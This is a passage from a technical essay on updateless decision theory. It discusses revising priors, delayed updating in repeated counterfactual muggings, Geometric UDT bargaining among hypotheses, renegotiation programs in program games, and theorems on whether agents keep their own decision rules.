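The agent could also apply the repair to worlds already in its prior, by treating any hypothesis whose prior weight is below some threshold as one it has not conceived of. When it finds itself in W, it would rebuild its prior as though W were new. This resembles what people do when they leave remote possibilities out of a decision. Romanovskiy cites Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, who recommended confining attention to a "small world" because nobody can plan for everything. *Belief revision revised* (Pearson 2025) defends the principle that one may rule out a possibility if and only if it is sufficiently improbable, but as part of a theory of belief, not policy choice.

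The threshold is hard to place. Steele and Stefánsson's definition suggests setting it by what the agent can take into account. A search with a tolerance of 10^-9 cannot reliably respond to worlds with prior weight much below 2^-30, so W would count as unconceived. But a faster computer would lower the threshold, and an agent that could take W's weight into account would lose its reason to reconsider W.

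A fixed threshold has a different problem. Suppose the threshold lies between 2^-40 and 2^-39, and Alice gives a weight of 0.2 to any type of predictor she meets whose prior weight was below it. She will swerve for a crazy type that takes 40 bits to describe and crash into one that takes 39, even though she originally considered the second type twice as likely.

The result also depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. A hypothesis with a weight of 2^-25 is above a threshold of 2^-30, but if ten bits of irrelevant detail split it into 1,024 equal variants, each has a weight of 2^-35 and falls below the threshold. Applying the threshold to observation histories would be worse, because any record of forty coin flips would count as a new discovery, and an agent that raised the weight of each record it observed would be updating on the flips.

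Even a well-chosen threshold would not give the agent a new weight for W. The agent knew that W was below the threshold because it had already given W a weight of 2^-40. If that weight was right, rebuilding the prior will produce it again. If it was wrong, the agent needs to correct the method that produced it, as it would for a world above the threshold.

### Changing how the agent sets its prior

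The agent could instead change the principles by which it sets its prior. Macé and colleagues meant to allow this kind of revision but left it out of their model, and they said it was unclear whether suitable principles exist. Of the three ways to apply the repair, this is the most promising for an exact universal prior, because it changes the weights directly and does not require a missing world or a threshold.

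Alice might decide, for example, that the length of a computer program is a poor guide to how opponents behave. If she considers how opponents evolve instead and arrives at one in five, she swerves. In the case of W and H, a better principle could lower the weight of H. Cutting it 1,500-fold has the same effect on the choice between A and B as raising W's weight 1,500-fold.

The danger is that Alice can reach almost any answer. She needs to raise the crazy type's weight by a factor of about 2^37, and changing the universal machine can do that with a translator only a few characters long. An agent that has just seen what kind of world it is in could easily choose whichever principle favours that world.

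The revision cannot favour every such world, however. At most nine incompatible hypotheses can each have a weight above 1/10, while as many as 2^40 could have 40-bit descriptions. A principle that lifts the crazy type above 1/10 must therefore single it out by something other than the length of its description. Its fit with what the agent has just seen would single it out, but a rebuilt prior is supposed to exclude observations.

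### A test for disguised updating

If the agent would not have raised W's weight had it conceived of W without finding itself there, then the revision is an update on o, even if the agent calls it a correction to its prior.

Suppose one Alice conceives of crazy predictors when she sees a predictor dare, and another reads about them before she has played anyone. If they otherwise know the same things, they should agree on the weight the crazy type should have had at time 0. If the first Alice chooses 0.5 and the second 0.02, the difference comes from the dare. A rule that gives weight one half to every newly learned type fails, because the second Alice might read about a hundred strange types and could not give one half to each.

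An agent also fails the test if it sees tails in counterfactual mugging and then decides that tails should have had a prior probability of 0.995. Any prior above about 0.99 makes it refuse to pay. If it had thought about the coin without seeing how it landed, it would have given tails a probability of one half.

Mahtani argues that a model of awareness growth should include the agent's dispositional attitudes towards propositions it is not yet aware of. The test concerns one such disposition, the weight the agent would have given W at time 0 if someone had described it. An agent that weights worlds by description length would have given W a weight of 2^-40. A higher weight requires a new principle, which the agent must be willing to apply to worlds it has not observed.

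An observation o may still prompt the revision by leading the agent to notice a flaw in its prior that it could have found by reflection. The revision passes if the reasons for the new weight do not include o. The agent could check this by listing W among many other worlds of similar length and having a copy of itself that has not seen o assign the weights.

Romanovskiy sympathetically discusses Strevens's proposal that an agent should set new priors whenever it conceives of something new, then condition them on all its past evidence. An open-minded updateless agent sets new priors but doesn't condition them on that evidence, while an agent that fails the test has in effect done both.

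A revision can fail the test without being a mistake. The AI that must learn which of two candidates is the human prior also fails it, because it has to observe people, as its designers intend. But such updating needs its own defence, because the argument for open-mindedness covers only weights the agent should have assigned before seeing any evidence.

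## Reopening the policy later by delayed updating or bargaining

An agent can also update its prior on evidence after a delay. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a rule for this called *Eventual Learning*. Let P_n be the agent's prior after conditioning on its first n steps of observations. At time t, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but may lag far behind t. If f(t) = log2 t, the agent uses 10 steps of evidence at step 1,024 and doesn't use 40 until step 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion.

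Learning-UDT, Demski's condition for limiting the influence of worlds like Lizard World, restricts the prior but keeps the updateless rule, while Eventual Learning changes the rule and allows any prior. An agent that satisfies both Eventual Learning and the ordinary updateless rule also satisfies learning-UDT. Demski used Eventual Learning mainly to show that an updateless agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and did not necessarily endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

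### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski's test case is a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week, indefinitely. Omega tosses one fair coin at the start. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 each week. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 for each week the agent would have paid after tails. An updateless agent that pays the first time will keep paying, because it evaluates the same trade under the same prior every week. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth payment, especially if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

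An agent that follows Eventual Learning pays for a while and then stops. Suppose each step is one week, and the agent learns at step 10, on Omega's first visit, that the coin landed tails. With f(t) = log2 t, it conditions on this at step 1,024, after 1,014 payments. If the agent discounts payoffs by 1% a week, paying forever has an ex ante value of $495,000 from the first visit on, and stopping at step 1,024 gives up only about $19 of that. A more patient agent loses more, giving up about 90% of the value if it discounts by 0.01% a week.

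A faster schedule learns sooner but gives up more of the benefit of being updateless, the same trade-off as in the two-stage method of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. For a discount of 1% a week:

| f(t) | Step at which 40 steps of evidence count | Payments to Omega | Ex ante value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| t/2 | 80 | 10 | 90% |
| √t | 1,600 | 90 | 40% |
| log2 t | 1.1 trillion | 1,014 | 0.004% |

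If Omega tosses a new coin every week, an agent on the logarithmic schedule can keep paying forever, because the latest toss is always too recent for the agent to have updated on it. The agent may still have learned from the early weeks that Omega keeps its word. Demski wanted this combination, but his definition doesn't guarantee it, because f(t) = t also satisfies learning-UDT, and an agent with that schedule never pays.

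One commenter on Demski's essay saw no difference between the weekly mugging and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition. The case for delayed updating therefore depends more on Lizard World, where the prior contains influences that nobody would endorse.

### What delay does for W

Suppose an agent in W chooses between A and B at every step, with the usual stakes, and H has a weight of 2^-20 and offers 0.001 for B. The gain from B in H counts about 1,500 times as much as the loss in W. If each step of evidence halves H's weight relative to W's, 11 such steps are enough to reverse the comparison, so an agent on the logarithmic schedule switches to A at step 2,048. If the agent needs 40 steps of evidence to single out W, it has to wait 1.1 trillion steps, or about 35,000 years at one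 step per second.

Delayed updating doesn't help with a choice that comes only once. At time t, the agent has conditioned only on observations up to time log2 t, which is always earlier than t, so it has never conditioned on the observation it is responding to. If o is the only observation that distinguishes W from H, the agent chooses B when it first sees o and conditions on o too late to change that choice.

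The agent would also want to stop itself from learning. At step 1,023 of the weekly mugging, it still gives heads and tails equal weight. With those weights, paying forever is worth about $490,000 more than stopping payment the next week, so the agent would sign a contract that fined it for stopping payments. Demski's imaginary critic raises this objection to any rule that updates.

### Bargaining over five requests

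Scott Garrabrant and a researcher known as Diffractor gave Demski a different suggestion. The agent still chooses its policy at the start, but it divides the prior into hypotheses and looks for a bargain, a policy they could all accept, instead of maximising the weighted sum V. In this metaphor, a hypothesis gains from a policy if the policy raises the agent's expected utility, calculated as though that hypothesis were true.

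Demski's toy case limits the weekly mugging to five requests. The agent starts with $500, and it maximises the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails:

| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
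| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Two payments give the highest product. An ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times, since each payment adds $4,950 to the ex ante value. Maximizing the product limits the sacrifice because the product falls to zero as the wealth in either branch approaches zero. If payments could be any size, an agent maximizing the product would give up 49.5% of its starting wealth, whatever the amount.

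This compromise depends on the *fallback policy*, which applies if there is no agreement. Demski assumed that the fallback leaves both branches with $0, so even a mugged agent with $300 counts as having gained. But an agent that refuses Omega keeps its $500 in both branches. If refusal is the fallback, every payment after tails is a loss, so the agent never pays. Demski acknowledged that the branch that benefits from the mugging has nothing to offer the branch that pays. He suggested that sometimes paying might be part of a larger bargain.

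Suppose a second Omega asks for $100 after heads and rewards the agent after tails if it would have paid after heads. Agreeing to both deals gains the agent $9,900 in each branch, so bargaining now leads the agent to pay both Omegas, though it would still refuse either deal on its own.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, found that the result of bargaining similarly depends on how decisions are grouped. In their example, Jenny divides her confidence between two moral theories. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. The donation matters much more under one theory, and the killing matters much more under the other. If she treats the decisions separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a fair coin for each. If she treats them together,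 the solution is to let the two die and donate to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10.

### Geometric UDT

Demski's 2025 post *Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a definite rule. The fallback is the policy of an updating agent. Let E_i(π) be the expected utility of policy π under hypothesis i, and let β be the fallback. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains:

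Π (E_i(π) − E_i(β))

The product runs over all the hypotheses. As a commenter pointed out, two negative gains have a positive product, so the rule must exclude policies that leave any hypothesis below its fallback value. Evidence affects the calculation through the fallback, because an updating agent gives a hypothesis more control as that hypothesis becomes more probable.

Demski's main example is the AI that thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be what is valuable, and that makes only rainbows if outcomes in other worlds count too. Diffractor coined the name *nosy neighbours* for hypotheses that value what happens in other worlds. These are less strange than they sound, since someone might care about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system that generates moving shapes on a grid, even when no computer is running it. Mathematics contains good approximations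 of many worlds, so values that apply to mathematical objects can apply to what the AI would have done in another world.

With a universe of rainbows worth 100 and one of puppies worth 90, the four policies have these values if outcomes in both worlds count fully:

| Policy | If rainbows are valuable | If puppies are valuable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
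| Follow the evidence | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Do the opposite of the evidence | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Geometric UDT starts from the fallback of following the evidence, which is worth 100 on one hypothesis and 90 on the other. Extra rainbows raise the first value and lower the second, and extra puppies do the reverse. No policy raises both values, so both stay at the fallback level.

Bargaining improves on the fallback only when there is something to trade. Suppose the rainbow world has room for 100 rainbows or 180 puppies, the puppy world has room for 200 rainbows or 90 puppies, and each item is worth 1 under the hypothesis that it is valuable. Following the evidence, by making rainbows in the rainbow world and puppies in the puppy world, is still worth 100 if rainbows are valuable and 90 if puppies are. Doing the reverse is worth 200 if rainbows are valuable and 180 if puppies are. The swap is better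 under both hypotheses, and Geometric UDT chooses it.

A successful bargain produces a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy is better on one hypothesis without being worse on another. Such a policy also maximises expected utility under some prior, though not necessarily the agent's own. Demski calls this other prior "fair" and the agent's own prior "honest". In the original example, the fair prior gives rainbows 9/19, or about 47%, and all four policies then have an expected utility of about 94.7. A small change in the weights around this point therefore drastically changes what an ordinary updateless agent does. If rainbows get more than 9/19, it makes only rainbows whatever it observes, and if they get less, it makes only puppies.

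### Whether the guarantee is worth having

In the discussion under Demski's post, a commenter defended making only rainbows. The commenter argued that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which universe the AI is in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that this seems wrong because people want the AI to follow a good process for working out their values, which the two hypotheses leave out.

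Demski replied that it depends on what the even odds represent. If they describe a person's preferences exactly, the AI should make only rainbows. If they describe uncertainty about what the person truly values, making only rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. He compared his approach to statistical methods that guarantee good results whatever the true value of an unknown quantity is. The commenter asked whether this distinction still holds if each hypothesis also cares equally about both worlds. Demski came to see the point, which is that the usual reason for wanting an AI to tie its values to ours assumes that we do not want to impose our values on versions of ourselves with different ones.

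Demski also argued that we know Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are. Geometric UDT guarantees at least the value of updating, but it can't be better than making only rainbows if rainbows are valuable, because making only rainbows is then worth 200 instead of 100. Someone who fears getting 0 has a reason to want the guarantee, but someone who trusts the even odds and wants the highest average does not.

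Another commenter proposed a simpler fix, giving the AI a goal that concerns only its own world. In the post, Demski had already considered giving nosy hypotheses zero probability, but rejected the idea because human values may well be nosy.

### A guarantee for W

An ordinary updateless agent lacks this guarantee for W. An updating agent that sees o chooses A, so the fallback is worth 0.9 in W, and the predictor in H gives no reward. Choosing B would gain a reward in H but lose 0.7 in W. If W and H are treated as separate hypotheses, an agent bound by the guarantee chooses A, however large the reward and however small the weight of W.

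The guarantee protects W only as well as updating would. If R, the heavier world that looks the same as W, is also possible, an updating agent that sees o chooses B, so W's fallback value is only 0.2. If the fallback were Thompson sampling instead, the agent would act for W about once in 1,025 times, which would raise the value in W to 0.2007.

Bargaining can also raise the utility in W above the fallback. Suppose choosing B with probability y lowers the utility in W by only 0.08y and raises the utility in H by 0.5y. H also contains a button that has no effect on the utility there, but a predictor in W adds 0.1 to the utility in W if the agent would press it. An updating agent in H has no reason to press it. If the agent agrees to press the button and to choose B with probability y, the gains are 0.1 − 0.08y in W and 0.5y in H. Their product is largest at y = 5/8, which adds 0.05 to the utility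 in W and about 0.31 in H.

### Weighting the product by probability

In the unweighted product, W counts as much as H despite having a millionth of H's weight. The result also depends on how the agent divides its hypotheses. If it splits H into two identical halves, the gain in H appears twice in the product, and the best y rises from 5/8 to 5/6.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by raising each theory's gain to the power of the agent's credence in that theory. Two copies of a theory with credences p and q then contribute x^p × x^q = x^(p+q), the same as one theory with credence p + q. *Geometric UDT* also offers weighting by probability as an option. Under this weighting, a smaller p always means less influence, because the choice of policy depends on proportional changes, and doubling a gain of any size multiplies the product by 2^p. This also holds for values below 1, where a commenter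 worried that the weighting would favour improbable hypotheses because a small exponent brings such a number closer to 1.

With these exponents and the usual weights of W and H, the best y in the button example is 1. The agent always chooses B, and W's gain falls from 0.05 to 0.02. W keeps its guarantee but gets little of the surplus.

Low weight also makes W's share of the surplus hard to calculate. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, maximising the weighted product of the gains is the same as maximising the weighted average of their logarithms. Doubling the gain in W adds only 2^-40 × ln 2, or about 6.3 × 10^-13, to that average, so a search with a tolerance of 10^-9 can stop before making that improvement. The fallback is easier to protect, since the agent can work out the updating response when it sees o.

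### When improbable worlds block every agreement

A guarantee for every hypothesis can greatly reduce expected payoff. In Alice's game of chicken, crazy predictors have a weight of 2^-40, so always daring loses her almost nothing on average. Geometric UDT excludes this policy because it does worse than updating would if the crazy hypothesis were true. Alice therefore swerves after every dare, and her expected payoff is −1.

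Weighting doesn't help, because the rule forbids any loss relative to the fallback, no matter how improbable the hypothesis is. Alice could drop the guarantee for hypotheses below some threshold, but a threshold high enough to let her dare would also remove the protection for W.

A universal prior makes this problem general because it includes lizards who reward the agent only if its policy matches an updating agent's in every situation. The fallback already earns their full reward, so any departure from updating is a loss in their world. If nothing else there can make up the loss, Geometric UDT never departs from updating. Demski had hoped that bargaining might justify mostly ignoring Lizard World, on the grounds that its demands are too greedy. Bargaining does protect W from lizards who reward B, but it cannot overrule lizards who reward updating, because the agent updates by default.

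Demski described a related failure. If the prior contains two hypotheses with exactly opposite utilities, any gain on one is a loss on the other, so both gains must be zero. The product is then zero for every permitted policy, even one that does much better on all the other hypotheses. Adding such a pair to the puppy and rainbow swap example leaves the agent indifferent between the swap and the fallback. Demski confirmed to a commenter that a single conflicting pair is enough to cause this. Exponents do not help, since zero to any positive power is zero.

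The agent could leave out hypotheses that cannot gain under any permitted policy, which would bring back the swap. This doesn't work if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, because any policy that is better on one hypothesis is then worse on another. Demski expects such opposites to be common with machine learning methods. A universal prior over values would also contain them, since a few extra bits turn a utility of u into 1 − u. Demski suggested requiring agreement only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, designed to include human values with very high probability. Whoever chose the coalition would also have to decide whether it included W.

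### Choosing what counts as a hypothesis

The outcome also depends on which possibilities the agent treats as separate hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying loses $100 under one of them, so Geometric UDT refuses. If a single hypothesis contains both outcomes of a fair coin, paying gains an expected $4,950, so the agent pays. Exponents do not remove this dependence, because they only ensure that splitting a hypothesis into identical copies does no harm.

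This choice could be useful in Demski's thought experiment about the human prior, where the designers could treat each of their two candidates as one hypothesis. If Omega's coin is fair under both, the AI pays Omega, because paying gains an average of $4,950 under each. But the AI does not sacrifice the value of following the evidence under one candidate to gain more under the other. *Geometric UDT* also proposes using the method to handle uncertainty about which prior is correct.

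W is then no longer a party to the bargain, and its protection depends on whether some candidate prior gives it enough weight. Suppose one candidate gives W a weight of 2^-40, another gives it 2^-10, and both give H 2^-20. Even if H offers a reward of 1, choosing B lowers expected utility under the second candidate, so the agent chooses A. If both candidates give W 2^-40, B raises expected utility under both, so the agent chooses B.

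### Whether foreseen renegotiation weakens a commitment

Others may take an agent's commitments less seriously if it will later reconsider its policy. With delayed updating, this danger depends on timing. Suppose Alice has committed to daring, and her opponent makes an irreversible dare at step 5. If f(t) = log2 t, she conditions on that dare at step 32. Her commitment holds if the cars meet before then, but she swerves if her opponent can prolong the confrontation that long. An opponent who knows her schedule therefore has a reason to dare and wait.

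Renegotiation by agreement is different, because each side can refuse. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies it in games where each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. In the paper's example, two assistants must schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, both players get 0. Each assistant might insist on its own player's favourite slot because it thinks the other will probably give way, and then the meeting doesn't take place.

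A *renegotiation program* adds a second chance to an ordinary default program:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default against it.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. If both programs map that outcome to the same improvement, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it plays its default action.

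In the scheduling example, both programs might replace a failed meeting with slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that if players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation, each expects to do at least as well with some program of this kind as with its default. Neither player is worse off if the programs agree on an improvement, and otherwise each gets what the default would have earned.

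The players might still disagree about which improvement to accept. In a more elaborate version, each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. Under similar assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players have no reason to prefer programs that guarantee them less than their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, this minimum is 1 for each player. They also showed that bargaining may not get the players more than this minimum.

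In a game of chicken, such programs could let both drivers swerve where they would otherwise crash. Each would still dare against an opponent who refused to renegotiate, so the commitment would keep its deterrent value. However, the assumption about punishment excludes an opponent who swerves for Alice's default program but dares once it contains a renegotiation clause. A predictor might do this if it expected the clause to make her softer. The model also assumes that players can read each other's code exactly, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call an idealisation.

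Renegotiation can also do harm before the dispute arises. In the *hold-up problem*, one party must make a costly investment, and the other can then demand better terms because the cost is already sunk. A party that foresees this may not invest at all, even though both would accept the new terms once the money was spent. In a 2011 experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, renegotiable option contracts raised the share of human pairs with high investment from 41.5% to 67.2%. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the same contracts made no difference between two AI language models, whose investments matched the theoretical equilibrium under every kind of contract. The guarantee for program games does not cover this problem, because it compares programs when the players submit them, with no earlier investment at stake.

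### When an agent keeps its own decision rule

Demski's critic had argued that any agent that updates has a reason to make itself updateless. Demski replied that nobody had proved an updateless agent would keep its own rule either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues later sketched proofs that it would, under certain assumptions. They say that a property *tiles* if an agent with that property has no motive to change it.

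The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on what the agent does and not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. The two policies have equal value because the world is fair, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

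Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later choices. A realistic agent has to do new work at each decision and cannot predict exactly what it will choose. UDT 1.0 is closer to a realistic agent because it chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in Dai's two-room game. The second theorem rules out such failures by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately.

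In a third theorem, the agent reasons about its own procedure. It knows that it will choose the response with the highest expected utility, but not which response that is. Each act of self-modification can change only one response, and the agent must expect its choices to fit together. It must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. They have no such theorem yet for agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations.

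A commenter on Demski's earlier essay also questioned the fairness assumption, arguing that a decision to act and an earlier decision to rewrite oneself may correlate with different facts about the world. A person who programs an AI to take some action probably decides much as other people do, while the AI, a thousand years later, may decide much as other advanced AIs do. The earlier agent might then prefer to fix the action in advance. Demski agreed that the theorems need an assumption to exclude such cases, but thought they would at least show whether an agent chooses its successor sensibly.

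Each of the three theorems uses a single prior to evaluate every option, so they don't support an agent that follows Eventual Learning, whose standard changes as it learns and which would accept a loss to prevent the change. The first theorem's argument does extend to an agent using Geometric UDT if the world is fair under every hypothesis, because two policies with the same behaviour then give the same product of gains. But the agent has to keep judging by that product. If it judged by its honest prior instead, it would value making only rainbows at 100 and following the evidence at 95, so it would prefer to turn itself into an ordinary updateless agent.

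If the theorems' assumptions hold, an ordinary updateless agent that chooses B in W is stable, so it has no motive to rewrite itself to choose A, even after it sees o. Anyone who thinks that choosing B is a mistake has to build the correction into the agent from the start.
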